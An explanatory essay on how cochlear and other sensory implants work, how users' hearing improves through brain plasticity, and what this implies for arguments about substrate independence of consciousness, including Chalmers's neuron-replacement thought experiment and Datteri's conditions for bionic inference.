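# Brain plasticity and what sensory implants show about the substrate of consciousness

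## Sensory implants, brain adaptation and the question of substrate

A sensory implant is an electronic device that stimulates nerve tissue to produce sensations that a damaged sense organ no longer supplies. The most common is the cochlear implant, which gives deaf people a sense of hearing. More than one million people have received one (Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic, 2026, *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration*). Researchers have also built implants for sight and touch. Users often perceive better after months of practice, partly because their brains change.

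Sensory implants interest philosophers because each one puts an artificial part into the chain of events leading to conscious experience. If a person can hear through a machine, conscious hearing may not need biological parts at every step. The slow improvement in users' hearing makes this reasoning harder to assess, since the brain changed as well as the ear.

Adaptation is any change in a user's percepts or performance over weeks to years of implant use. A percept is what the user consciously experiences when the device stimulates the nerve, as distinct from a test score. Plasticity is a lasting change in the connections or responses of nervous tissue through experience, injury or altered input, and is one possible cause of adaptation.

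### How a cochlear implant works

In a healthy ear, sound vibrates a membrane inside the cochlea, a spiral tube. Hair cells along the membrane convert the vibration into signals in the auditory nerve. Cells near the entrance of the spiral respond best to high frequencies and cells near its tip to low ones, and the auditory pathway preserves this frequency map up to the cortex. In many deaf people, the hair cells have died or stopped working but much of the nerve survives. A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the nerve.

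*Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners* sets out the basic steps that all current cochlear implants follow. A microphone outside the head turns sound into an electrical signal. A processor splits that signal into neighbouring frequency bands, compresses the range of loudness in each, and extracts the band's envelope, the slow rise and fall of its strength. The result passes by radio through the skin to a receiver, which drives a thin array of electrodes inside the cochlea. Each electrode gives off short pulses of current whose size follows the envelope of one band. Low bands go to the deepest electrodes and high bands to those nearest the entrance, imitating the cochlea's natural frequency map. When someone says "sea", the hiss of the "s" mostly drives electrodes near the entrance, and the vowel then drives others deeper in.

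The processor sends pulses to the electrodes in turn, so that their currents interfere less. Many processors also stimulate only the strongest bands at each moment, for example eight of twenty (Carlyon and Goehring, 2021, *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century*).

A cochlear implant sends the nerve a much coarser signal than a healthy ear does. It has between about 12 and 22 electrodes in place of some 3,500 inner hair cells, and even the electrode count overstates its resolution. The fluid in the cochlea conducts electricity, so current from one electrode spreads along a broad stretch of nerve, and each nerve cell responds to several electrodes carrying different frequency bands. *An Evaluation of the Temporal Integrator Processing Strategy for Cochlear Implants* cites studies in which speech understanding improved little beyond four to eight independent channels,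 though newer work finds gains beyond eight to twelve for some devices. Engineers have tried to focus the current more tightly, but Carlyon and Goehring found that this brought little or no benefit for speech.

Implants also lose timing detail. The envelope omits the rapid oscillation within each band, which helps a normal listener hear pitch. Some processors now encode part of this detail in the timing of the pulses, but implant users have great trouble telling pulse rates apart above roughly 300 per second. The state of the nerve also varies along the cochlea, so two electrodes in the same ear can differ markedly in how well they convey a change in loudness or a brief gap.

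A further problem concerns where the electrodes lie. The array usually reaches only the first one to one and a half turns of the spiral, so it may not directly stimulate the nerve cells that naturally serve the lowest frequencies. The processor still has to send the low frequencies of speech somewhere. Frequency-to-place mismatch is the gap between the sound frequency that an electrode carries and the frequency naturally served by the nerve cells it stimulates. Researchers often express it in semitones:

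mismatch = 12 × log₂ (natural frequency of the place ÷ frequency assigned to the electrode)

If an electrode carries sound at 1,000 Hz but sits where a healthy cochlea responds to 2,000 Hz, the mismatch is 12 semitones, or one octave. For someone who remembers normal hearing, the frequencies that make up speech arrive at different places in the cochlea than they used to.

Sahara, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes*, measured the mismatch from CT scans of adults who had all received the same 12-electrode array. Their processors covered 70 to 8,500 Hz. In the 38 patients whose arrays were fully inserted, the deepest electrode lay on average at the place in the cochlea that naturally responds to about 286 Hz. Among 35 patients with speech scores, those with a larger mismatch tended to recognize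 consonants less well three months after activation (a correlation of −0.52). The correlation with sentence scores was weaker and shrank from −0.35 at three months to −0.13 at twelve, which would fit with users learning to use context to work around the shift. This interpretation is tentative because only the three-month consonant result survived correction for multiple comparisons, and patients with a small mismatch also had deeper electrodes, which may help for other reasons.

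### Implants for sight and touch

Implants for the other senses enter the nervous system at a wider range of points. Shah, Pathuri and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, order visual devices by entry point, from the retina to the optic nerve, the thalamus and the visual cortex. Retinal implants do the work of dead photoreceptors and need living cells in the inner retina to pass the signal on. The Argus II, which US regulators approved in 2013, sent images from a camera to electrodes on the retina's inner surface. Its best users had an acuity of 20/1260, meaning that they had to stand 20 feet from an object that a normal eye can make out at 1,260 feet. Cortical implants bypass the eye and the optic nerve and stimulate the visual cortex, where they produce phosphenes, or spots of light. Touch implants stimulate either the nerves that remain in an amputee's arm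 or, in people with spinal cord injuries, the area of cortex that represents the hand. These differences determine the size of the biological remainder, the part of the user's nervous system that the implant leaves in place. The remainder runs from the auditory nerve up to the cortex with a cochlear implant, but is much smaller with a cortical implant, which bypasses more of the natural route.

### How hearing improves after activation

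The best figures on improvement come from adults who became deaf after learning language. *Longitudinal Speech Recognition Changes After Cochlear Implant* (Ma, Fried and colleagues, 2022) pooled 22 studies of 1,954 such adults and averaged the percentage of speech they recognised.

| Time | Words in quiet | Sentences in quiet | Sentences in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before implantation | 9.8% | 18.9% | 14.8% |
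| 3 months | 48.4% | 70.2% | 46.2% |
| 6 months | 53.7% | 74.1% | 50.8% |
| 12 months | 60.0% | 80.9% | 62.1% |
| 24 months | 60.3% | 83.8% | no data |

Most of the gain comes by three months. Later rises are mostly small enough to fall within the tests' measurement error. The one exception is a widely used test of sentences in noise, on which scores rose by another 15.5 points between three and twelve months.

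Not all of the early jump came from adaptation. Before surgery these patients listened through a failing ear, and three months later they listened through an implant, so some of the difference appeared as soon as an audiologist switched the device on. Studies that begin at activation give a better idea of what follows. Petersen, Gjedde and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical Plasticity after Cochlear Implantation*, first tested 11 Danish adults within two weeks of activation, when they already understood a moderate amount of speech. Six months later their sentence scores had risen by 51 points, mostly in the first three months. The sentences all had the same grammatical pattern, so familiarity with it may account for part of the gain.

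In August 2026, Jiam and Younan, of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues published results from a much larger group of 530 implanted ears, which improved more gradually. Word scores rose by about 4.4 points a month in the first two months after activation and by roughly 0.1 points a month between six and twelve months. Patients fell into lower, moderate and higher groups, which started at different levels but improved at about the same rate. The score at one month accounted for about 45% of the variation in scores at one year, compared with 3% for the score before surgery. Much of the difference between successful and struggling users is therefore already present after a month, though a month is long enough for some fast learning.

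Mo and colleagues followed 19 adults from the day their implants were activated. Sentence recognition in noise levelled off at about six months, but recognition in quiet was still improving at twelve, as was the ability to pick out spoken digits from competing voices at other positions in the room. Scalp recordings made while participants listened to stories showed that the cortical response that follows the rise and fall of speech grew stronger until about six months and then held steady. The study had no control group, so practice with the tasks could explain some of the behavioural improvement.

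Baungaard, Sandvej and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Danish Adults*, found a small further gain in the second year. By twelve months, their 46 participants could follow sentences at a speech-to-noise ratio 4.7 decibels lower than before implantation, and by twenty-four months they had gained about another decibel. Most wore a hearing aid in the other ear during testing, so the figures reflect both devices. Users' own impressions follow a similar course. In *Predictors of Early and Long-Term Sound Quality Ratings*, 339 adults' ratings of sound quality rose steadily up to six months and did not change significantly after that.

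People vary widely around these averages. *Preliminary Evidence to Support a De-Escalated Cochlear Implant Programming Paradigm* reviews one study in which the median time to a plateau was 2.9 months, but the middle half of users ranged from 0.9 to 9 months. Hearing history matters a great deal. Petersen and colleagues also tested four adults who had been deaf since before they learned language, and these four made little or no progress in six months. Not all the improvement comes from the brain. Ma and colleagues point out that users come to tolerate louder stimulation and that audiologists keep adjusting the device during the same months.

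### Kinds of plasticity

At the smallest scale, plasticity is synaptic, meaning that connections between nerve cells strengthen, weaken, form or disappear. In implant users, researchers can only infer these changes from scans, electrical recordings and behaviour. Mo and colleagues warn that their scalp recordings are not evidence of any specific synaptic mechanism.

Altered neural tuning is a change in what a nerve cell responds to, such as a particular frequency or pulse rate. The clearest evidence comes from animals. In the experiments that Carlyon and Goehring review, cats deafened at birth lost much of the orderly frequency map in their auditory cortex. Long-term implant stimulation in kittenhood largely prevented this loss, and stimulation that began in adulthood partly reversed it in some animals. Stimulation in adulthood also restored the ability of midbrain cells to fire in time with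 fast pulses. However, experimenters usually set the current to produce a similar overall response in each animal, and if long-stimulated animals need more current, that alone could improve the timing. It is less certain whether human tuning changes in a comparable way, and studies of changing pitch in implant users bear on this question.

Perceptual learning is an improvement in a person's ability to extract information from a sensory signal. It can occur even if the early stages of the auditory pathway respond as before. People with normal hearing can learn to understand speech that a computer has degraded to resemble an implant's output, and the skill carries over to words they have not practised. Implant users benefit from training too. Carlyon and Goehring describe an experiment in which ten users with poor to moderate scores practised telling syllables apart for an hour a day, five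 days a week, for a month. Their recognition of vowels improved by 14% and of consonants by 16%, although the test used different talkers from the training. Familiarity with the procedure is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters had tested everyone repeatedly before the training. Perceptual learning presumably depends on synaptic change somewhere in the brain, so "perceptual learning" and "synaptic change" may describe one event at different levels.

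Plasticity also occurs before implantation. When the ear stops supplying input, parts of the auditory cortex may begin to respond to sight, which researchers call cross-modal takeover. Some studies found that implant users whose auditory cortex responded strongly to visual stimuli understood less speech, and concluded that vision had taken over cortex needed for hearing. But other researchers measured responses to visual speech before surgery and found that stronger responses predicted better hearing six months after implantation. Carlyon and Goehring note that even the negative correlation could arise either because takeover causes poor hearing or because poor signals from the ear lead the brain to rely more on lip-reading, which would help the user.

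### Substrate and function

The substrate of a mental process is the physical material and structures in which it takes place. For human hearing, as far as anyone knows, these are living nerve cells, their connections and their chemistry. Substrate independence is the claim that a conscious process could occur in non-biological parts if they were organised in the right way. Substrate dependence is the opposing claim, under which a machine could copy the organisation of the auditory brain in every detail and still hear nothing, because it would lack something that living tissue has.

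Functionalism is the view that mental states are determined by their causes, their effects and their relations to one another, not by what they are made of. For a functionalist, a state counts as pain because injury causes it and because it leads to distress, pulling away and the wish that it would stop. Functionalists usually accept substrate independence, since other materials might perform the same functions. But someone could accept functionalism and still doubt substrate independence, because they suspect that the relevant functions are so fine-grained that only nerve cells can perform them.

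A cochlear implant replaces a small part of the biological machinery of hearing, and its users clearly hear. If the brain had to change before the implant worked well, what did the artificial part contribute? One answer is that it supplied a crude signal and living tissue did everything essential to the experience. Another is that hearing persisted even though both the signals and the tissue that handles them changed, so it cannot depend on any particular piece of tissue. Neither side can claim that the implant is useless until the brain has adapted, because the adults in Petersen and colleagues' study already understood some speech within two weeks of activation.

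## How an implant is meant to count as evidence, and where adaptation interferes

The reasoning that leads from a working implant to a claim about substrate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An artificial part took over the role of a biological part.
2. Experience of the relevant kind continued or returned.
3. Nothing else changed that could explain this.
4. Therefore the experience did not need the biology of the replaced part.

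A cochlear implant replaces the hair cells, and the resulting experience is hearing. This supports a fairly modest conclusion, because even someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue is unlikely to locate it in the hair cells, which may cause hearing without being part of the experience. An argument for substrate independence has to extend the reasoning to the auditory nerve, the brainstem and the cortex, and assume that replacing each of them would also preserve the experience.

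The premise about experience is the least problematic. Adults who lost their hearing and then received an implant say that they hear, and there is no more reason to doubt them than to doubt anyone else. The premise fits people born deaf less well, because they never had hearing that could continue or return.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that nothing else changed. Suppose a surgeon replaces a torn knee ligament with a synthetic one, and six months later the patient walks without trouble. If she has spent those months strengthening her thigh muscles, the muscles may now be steadying the knee while the ligament contributes little. Her walking shows that a knee can work without its natural ligament, but not that the synthetic one does what the natural one did.

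### What adaptation does to the premises

Implants raise the same doubt. If plasticity in the auditory brain explains part of what users gain in the months after activation, then the implant is not the only change that could explain the result. How much this weakens the argument depends on the result cited. Such plasticity may well explain why a user can follow a conversation after a year, but it cannot explain why the same user hears anything on the day an audiologist switches the device on, because the brain has had no time to reorganise in response to it.

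The premise that the artificial part took over the biological part's role is also open to doubt, because its truth depends on how precisely that role is described. In broad terms, hair cells turn sound into nerve signals that keep high and low frequencies apart, and an implant does this too. But hair cells also produce a particular pattern of firing in the auditory nerve, and an implant produces nothing close to it. The premise is therefore true only if the role is described broadly, and a broad description supports a weaker conclusion, since some of the omitted detail might have mattered to what the person experienced.

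The brain may also have taken over some of the lost part's work. A user who receives a blurred consonant can often infer from the rest of the sentence what the hair cells would once have signaled. The scores that Ma and colleagues pooled are consistent with this, since users did much better on sentences than on single words. People with normal hearing also use context, so the gap does not measure compensation. Still, a good sentence score probably overstates how much of the hair cells' role the device has taken over.

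Not all learning is compensation of this kind. A user may learn that a certain thin buzz means "s". Hair cells never interpreted sounds, so a brain that learns to interpret the buzz has not taken over their job. The device may still fill the hair cells' role, coarsely described, and the only false premise is that nothing else changed. When the brain fills in a consonant that the device failed to convey, the premise that the device fills the hair cells' role is also doubtful.

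### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A well-known thought experiment avoids these problems by making the artificial parts perfect. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, traces it to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it in 1980 to criticise the philosopher John Searle's view that having a mind depends on what a system is made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, worked it out in detail. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.)

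In Chalmers's version, a silicon chip first replaces a single neuron. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn the response back into signals that neighbouring neurons can use. A second chip then replaces the neuron next door, and the two chips communicate directly. The process continues until no neurons remain. Each chip performs "precisely the same local function" as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves as before at every stage.

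Suppose that the all-silicon system at the end has no experience. Experience must then have disappeared during the replacement. If it disappeared all at once, replacing one neuron switched off a whole field of consciousness, a kind of jump found nowhere else in the known laws of nature. If it faded, there was someone at the halfway point, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe watches a basketball game, sees the players' uniforms as a tepid pink and insists that they are bright red. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

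Chalmers considers both outcomes very unlikely and concludes that experience would probably not fade at all. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences. He uses "functional organisation" to mean how the states of a system's parts depend on one another and on its inputs.

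Searle had suggested a different ending, in which the patient realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that this realisation has nowhere in the system to occur, because the remaining neurons work as they did before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did.

This answer depends on the substitutes being exact. Because the chips send the same signals as the lost neurons would have, the rest of the brain has nothing to adapt to. A cochlear implant sends the auditory nerve different signals than a healthy cochlea would, from the moment it is switched on, so the user's brain has a great deal to adapt to. Users can also notice and report that the sound is strange, which Joe cannot do.

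A brain keeps learning even when exact substitutes replace its neurons, and the substitutes learn too. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a reversible version of the thought experiment in which the original neurons lie dormant while a digital simulation does their work. Before the neurons resume, someone has to update them with any changes in the simulation, such as changes in synaptic strength. The thought experiment excludes only changes that the replacement itself causes. Godfrey-Smith points out that people change over time whether or not anyone replaces their neurons, so calling someone "unchanged" by the replacement means that their history with it matches the history they would have had without it. By that standard, implant users change a great deal.

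Chalmers supports the claim that an artificial neuron is possible in principle by pointing to existing artificial limbs and the likely development of artificial eyes. Today's sensory implants give this claim only limited support, because they show that electronics can stimulate nerve tissue well enough to produce useful sensations, which is much easier than matching everything a neuron does.

### Can a substitute be exact?

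Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material does not make sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or fall slightly out of step with its neighbours. These tiny differences accumulate as chips replace more neurons, and the person's behaviour changes in small ways too. There is then no reason to expect experience to stay the same, and it might change slightly at first and considerably later.

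Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), similarly argues that what a part does restricts what it can be made of. One of her examples, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth repeats in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), is nitric oxide. It carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute for a neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites a study in which some of the electrical pulses that neurons fire helped protect the cells from harmful by-products of their metabolism. If so, part of a neuron's signalling depends on its being alive.

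Chalmers himself offers one functionalist reply, that his principle is conditional. It covers any system with the same organisation as a conscious one, and it would still be true if no silicon system could have that organisation. This defends the principle but makes it less useful, because a principle about exact duplicates does not directly apply to a device as coarse as a cochlear implant.

Chalmers has also replied that the duplicate need not be exact. Neurons are noisy, so the same neuron might respond in a range of ways to the same situation. A chip that responds within that range does as well as the neuron itself reliably can. Godfrey-Smith accepts that noise matters but answers that neurons also change through use. How a neuron responds today depends partly on what it did yesterday, so the effects of small differences between the chip and the neuron compound over time.

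Godfrey-Smith seems to have the stronger argument here, at least over long periods, because neurons change through use. If a chip is slightly inexact, its neighbours receive slightly different signals and develop differently from how they otherwise would have. The patient's brain then adapts to the chip as an implant user's brain adapts to an implant, though to a much smaller degree. But a functionalist can accept all this, because functionalism predicts that experience will drift if the functions do, and the drift would then be due to the changed functions rather than to silicon as such. Godfrey-Smith agrees that his objection leaves open whether biological details matter. He argues separately, and more tentatively, that they do, based on the large-scale electrical rhythms of nervous systems.

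The philosopher Ned Block objects even to the perfect version. If consciousness depends on the substrate, it would change as the chips went in, whatever the person said, and ruling this out in advance assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing it as a change. The functionalist can answer that Chalmers argued for his conclusion rather than assuming it. He rejected the alternative because it implies that a rational person would be wrong about almost everything he feels. The main disagreement is over whether that implication is a good enough reason to reject it.

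Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to show that consciousness could end as chips replace neurons without ending at any single neuron, and without anyone who is definitely conscious being mistaken about what they experience. He accepts that the chips are exact and starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of activity spread across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, speck by speck. At some stage it is indefinite whether there is a bronze statue on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, at some point it is indefinite whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, such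 as an experience of tepid pink.

This solution depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to accept because it seems that there must either be something it is like to be Joe or not. Mogensen replies that animals evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. He also points out that "brain activity" is a vague term, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity has reason to expect borderline cases.

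The second assumption is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Without it, a critic could imagine the surgeons replacing all the visual neurons first. Joe would then definitely hear the crowd and definitely see nothing, yet he would make the same bizarre error as before by describing the uniforms. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. Block, who favours a biological view of consciousness, leans towards theories on which activity in the visual areas can be conscious by itself. Mogensen notes that these theories also weaken Chalmers's case in another way, because they make it more likely that people have experiences they cannot report.

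None of this casts doubt on the hearing of someone with a cochlear implant, whose brain is still biological. But if Mogensen is right, a person could accept that electronics can replace the hair cells, and perhaps the auditory nerve too, and still deny that a silicon brain would be conscious.

The case for substrate independence does not depend on neuron replacement. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (Pober and Schwitzgebel, 2026) responds to the criticisms by Cao, Block and Seth with a new argument that consciousness can arise in physical media other than those of the animals now living on Earth. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether the argument extends to computer chips.

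### Confounders and mediators

The brain's response to an implant is a confound in the loose sense of the word, which covers any factor other than the one under study that could account for the result. Practice with the hearing tests is also a confound in this sense.

Causal analysis uses the stricter term "confounder" for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose clinics prefer to implant people who lost their hearing recently, and these people would understand more speech even without an implant. Comparing people with and without implants would then overstate the device's benefit, because hearing history affects both who receives an implant and how much speech they understand.

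An implant changes the brain, and that change then affects what the user perceives. A factor that carries an effect in this way is a mediator. The change is not a confounder, because it doesn't influence who receives an implant. More exactly, plasticity is the mediator, and adaptation is part of the outcome. The diagram below shows both, with an arrow wherever one thing influences another.

```
              hearing history
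               /           \
              v             v
      implantation -----> experience
               \             ^
                v           /
             change in the brain
```

If a coin toss decided who received an implant, hearing history would no longer influence implantation, and the confounding would disappear. But the implant would still act through the brain changes it causes, so even a perfect clinical trial would not solve the philosophical problem. Changes that deafness causes before surgery, such as vision taking over auditory cortex, are confounders, like hearing history.

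A clinician wants to know how much better her patients will hear with an implant, and she has no reason to exclude improvement that comes through learning. This is the total effect of implantation. The argument about substrate depends instead on the effect of the device with the brain held fixed.

To state the difference exactly, let E(i, b) be how well a person perceives speech when the implant is working (i = 1) or absent (i = 0) and the brain is in state b. Let B(1) be the state that the brain reaches after a year with the implant, and B(0) the state that the same brain would have reached over that year without it. Then:

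total effect = E(1, B(1)) − E(0, B(0))

direct effect = E(1, B(0)) − E(0, B(0))

effect through the brain = E(1, B(1)) − E(1, B(0))

An implant's total effect is the sum of its direct effect and its effect through changes in the brain. An invented patient might recognise 10% of words without an implant, 30% with an implant and an unadapted brain, and 60% with an implant after a year of use. The total effect is 50 points, of which 20 are direct and 30 come through changes in the brain. In Chalmers's thought experiment, exact chips ensure that the remaining neurons end up in the same state with or without the replacement, so the total effect equals the direct effect. With a real implant, the total effect can be large even if the direct effect is small.

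The later 30-point gain depends on both the device and the changes in the patient's brain, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. If she switches the device off after a year, she recognises perhaps 10% of words again, even though her brain has adapted. The device therefore makes a difference of 50 points once her brain has adapted, compared with 20 before.

"With the brain held fixed" is therefore incomplete until we specify which brain. For a claim about what the hair cells contributed to normal hearing, the relevant brain is the one that worked with them before the person went deaf, which may differ from both B(0) and B(1). No patient provides exactly that comparison, because deafness has usually altered the brain before surgery. Someone who lost their hearing a few weeks before activation would come closest. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri has formalized the requirement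 that the rest of the system stay unchanged as a condition on such inferences.

Even if a real implant fails that condition, it still shows that a person without working hair cells can hear, however much the brain has adapted. The stronger claim, that the device does by itself what the hair cells did, is doubtful. That claim matters when the argument is extended to replacing parts deeper in the brain. Suppose each artificial part works only because the living tissue around it reorganises. The first replacements would succeed, which would suggest that the rest would too. But each one would leave less tissue to reorganise, and the last would leave none. A functionalist can reply that engineers might build artificial parts that reorganise as neurons do, like the digital neurons in Shanahan's story. That may be so, but the improvement of cochlear implant users is no evidence for it, because as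 far as anyone knows the reorganising happens in their living tissue.

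## Must the rest of the brain stay unchanged? Datteri, Craver and Chirimuuta

In a similar debate, philosophers of neuroscience have asked whether researchers can draw conclusions about how ordinary nervous systems work from living nervous tissue connected to a machine, since the connection tends to change the tissue. Edoardo Datteri argued in *Simulation experiments in bionics* (2009) that such conclusions are safe only under certain conditions, one of which is that the connection does not change the tissue in this way. Carl Craver raised his own doubts in 2010. Chirimuuta replied in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain* (2013) that changing the brain can be a good way to explain it.

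Datteri, Craver and Chirimuuta write about the mechanisms by which nervous systems control movement and process information, not about consciousness. Many of their examples are brain–computer interfaces that read signals from the brain to move a cursor or a robotic arm, whereas a sensory implant sends signals into the brain. Both raise the question of what a working hybrid of brain and machine reveals about the part the machine replaced.

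### The lamprey experiment

Datteri's main example is an experiment on the lamprey that Pavel Zelenin and colleagues published in 2000. The lamprey is a jawless, eel-shaped fish that swims with its back up and rights itself when something rolls it over. Deliagina, Beloozerova and colleagues (2014) describe how it does this in *Contribution of supraspinal systems to generation of automatic postural responses*. Balance organs in the head detect the tilt and excite reticulospinal neurons, which run from the brainstem down the spinal cord and form a left group and a right group. Rolling to the right mainly excites the left group, which makes the body roll back to the left, and rolling to the left does the reverse. The fish settles at the angle where both groups are equally active, which is normally upright.

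This account also explains some stranger behaviour. Light shining on the left eye excites the left group and inhibits the right, so the balance point shifts and the fish swims tilted towards the light. If the right balance organ is missing, the left group loses most of its input, so the two groups have no balance point and the fish rolls continuously to the right.

Zelenin's team wanted to know how activity in these neurons becomes a rolling movement. Reduced to its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the fish rolls towards the side whose neurons are more active, and rolls harder when the difference is larger:

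roll to the left = k × (left activity − right activity)

Here k is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. To test the idea, the team fixed a lamprey to a motorised platform, so that its own muscles no longer controlled its posture. Electrodes recorded the activity of its reticulospinal neurons, and a computer converted this activity into commands for the motor that tilted the platform. The lamprey's balance organs sensed the new angle and the neurons responded, closing the loop.

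When the experimenters tipped the platform, the hybrid righted itself. Deliagina, Zelenin and their colleagues report that it also reproduced the effects of lighting one eye and of losing a balance organ. They concluded that the spinal cord and muscles turn nerve signals into rolling roughly as the device did.

### Datteri's three conditions

Datteri argues that this kind of inference is safe only if three things are true:

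1. The interface does not disturb the normal working of the system in uncontrolled ways.
2. The hybrid and the original system are identical except for the replaced part.
3. The device follows the rule that the hypothesis ascribes to the part it replaces.

The interface matters because an electrode that irritated the neurons might make the hybrid fail even if the hypothesis were correct. The third condition ensures that the experiment tests the intended hypothesis and not some other rule that ended up in the device. Datteri takes the second, the no-plasticity condition, to require that the implant has caused no lasting changes in the remaining living tissue.

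The reason for this requirement is easiest to see in symbols. Let B be the way the brainstem turns a tilt into nerve signals, S the way the spinal cord and muscles turn those signals into movement, and D the way the device does so. B′ is the brainstem's behaviour once the device is connected. Then:

movement of the intact fish = S(B(tilt))

movement of the hybrid = D(B′(tilt))

Suppose the two movements match. If the brainstem has not changed, so that B′ = B, then D and S must respond alike to every signal the brainstem sent during the test. The experimenters know D because they built it, so they have learned something about S. If the brainstem has changed, they can no longer infer from the match that D and S respond alike, because the change may have cancelled out an error in the device.

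For example, suppose a certain tilt makes the neurons fire 20 extra impulses per second and the spinal cord turns each impulse into half a degree of correction, for a total of 10 degrees. A badly designed device might produce a full degree per impulse. At first it would overcorrect. But if the brainstem learned to send 10 extra impulses instead of 20, the hybrid would again correct by 10 degrees, and an experimenter who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the spinal cord produces a full degree per impulse.

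Zelenin's team observed the hybrid lamprey straight after connecting it, without training, so its brainstem had little time to adapt. Datteri therefore considers the experiment sound in this respect.

Even so, staying upright is an easy test to pass, because the platform comes to rest where the two groups are equally active whatever the value of k, provided that the correction is not so strong that it overshoots. The result is therefore better evidence about the balance point and the direction of the correction than about the correction's strength. An unchanged brain makes the inference possible, but how much the experiment can show also depends on how demanding the test is.

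### Why most implants fail the no-plasticity condition

Chirimuuta points out that the lamprey case is unusual. She writes that every brain–machine interface used in humans and other mammals up to that time had relied on some reorganisation of the neural circuits connected to the device. One of her examples comes from Andrew Schwartz's laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, where monkeys learned to feed themselves marshmallows with a robotic arm. The researchers did not need to place their electrodes precisely, because the monkeys' brains adjusted their signals to suit the decoding program.

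Chirimuuta compares the brain to an imaginary British motor built for 240 volts. It runs too slowly when plugged into the 110-volt American supply through an ordinary adaptor. But this motor can modify its own components, and after a while it runs at full speed, as if it had grown a transformer. Her main sensory example is the cochlear implant, which provides so few frequency channels that the auditory cortex has to adapt to make the best use of the signal.

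A typical cochlear implant user does not meet the no-plasticity condition even at activation, because deafness has already changed the auditory system. Testing people on the first day, as Zelenin's team did with the lamprey, would avoid most of the later changes but not the ones caused by deafness.

Whether a cochlear implant meets the third condition depends on how precisely the hypothesis describes the hair cells' role. An implant with a large frequency-to-place mismatch breaks the rule that each frequency goes to a particular place along the nerve, but still follows the looser rule that higher frequencies go nearer the entrance of the cochlea.

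Whether the no-plasticity condition is met also depends on what "identical" means. Chirimuuta distinguishes a weak sense, in which the tissue is functionally equivalent before and after, from a strong one, in which its anatomy and physiology are effectively indistinguishable. A monkey that has learned to use a robotic arm may still reach with its own arm as well as before, although the circuits in its motor cortex have changed. That would satisfy the weak sense but not the strong one. She thinks Datteri must mean the strong sense, because he treats plastic changes themselves as a violation of the condition.

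The inference requires less than this, only that B′ = B, meaning that the remaining tissue responds to the same inputs in the same way during the task. A few new synapses would not matter if they left these responses unchanged. But it is not enough for the whole system to perform as well as before, because it can also do so when the brain compensates for a bad device. Researchers can rarely measure B′ completely, so ruling out plasticity altogether is the cautious way to make sure that the responses have not changed.

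### Craver on what a working prosthesis proves

Craver asked what a working prosthesis adds to the evidence for a model of the brain. He distinguished several kinds of validity. A model has affordance validity if it could replace its target in a larger system and do the target's job. It has phenomenal validity if it turns inputs into outputs in much the same way as the target. ("Phenomenal" here refers to a component's behaviour, not felt experience.) It has mechanistic validity if its parts, their activities and their organisation are relevantly similar to the target's.

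In Craver's view, a successful prosthesis is a decisive test only of affordance validity, which means it shows that the brain makes available mechanisms that a device can commandeer. For testing the other kinds of validity, a prosthesis has no particular advantage over an ordinary model or simulation. The general reason is multiple realization, which means that different physical structures can carry out the same function. A heart-lung machine, for example, keeps a patient alive during surgery without working like a heart or lungs. Plasticity adds to the difficulty by widening the range of inputs and outputs that a brain can learn to use. Craver called this situation a blessing for engineers and "a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers".

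By these standards a cochlear implant has considerable affordance validity, since many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room. Its phenomenal validity is much lower because it produces a different pattern of firing in the auditory nerve. Its mechanistic validity is lower still, since it separates frequencies with electronic filters instead of a vibrating membrane. These differences matter for claims about replacing brain tissue. Van der Weij and Erden (2025), in *Memory, identity, and technology*, argue that the developers of a hippocampal memory prosthesis adopt functionalist positions, on which functionally equivalent technology can take over a brain function. If Craver is right, a patient's improvement with such a device would not show that the device was equivalent to the tissue it replaced.

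In a 2017 reply to Craver, Datteri accepted that affordance validity does not guarantee the other kinds of validity, but denied that a working prosthesis is therefore uninformative. Craver had written that no existing device took its input from just the neurons that normally move an animal's limbs. Datteri countered that the lamprey device was driven by the neurons that normally control the animal's roll, and that in that setting its success was good evidence that its input–output behaviour was right. He also pointed out that evidence can narrow the possibilities without leaving only one. If a device works, its mechanism remains a candidate for how the brain does the job, and if it fails, researchers have a reason to drop that candidate. He cites a robot lobster that could not find the source of a smell as real lobsters do, which led its builders to reject their hypothesis about lobster navigation.

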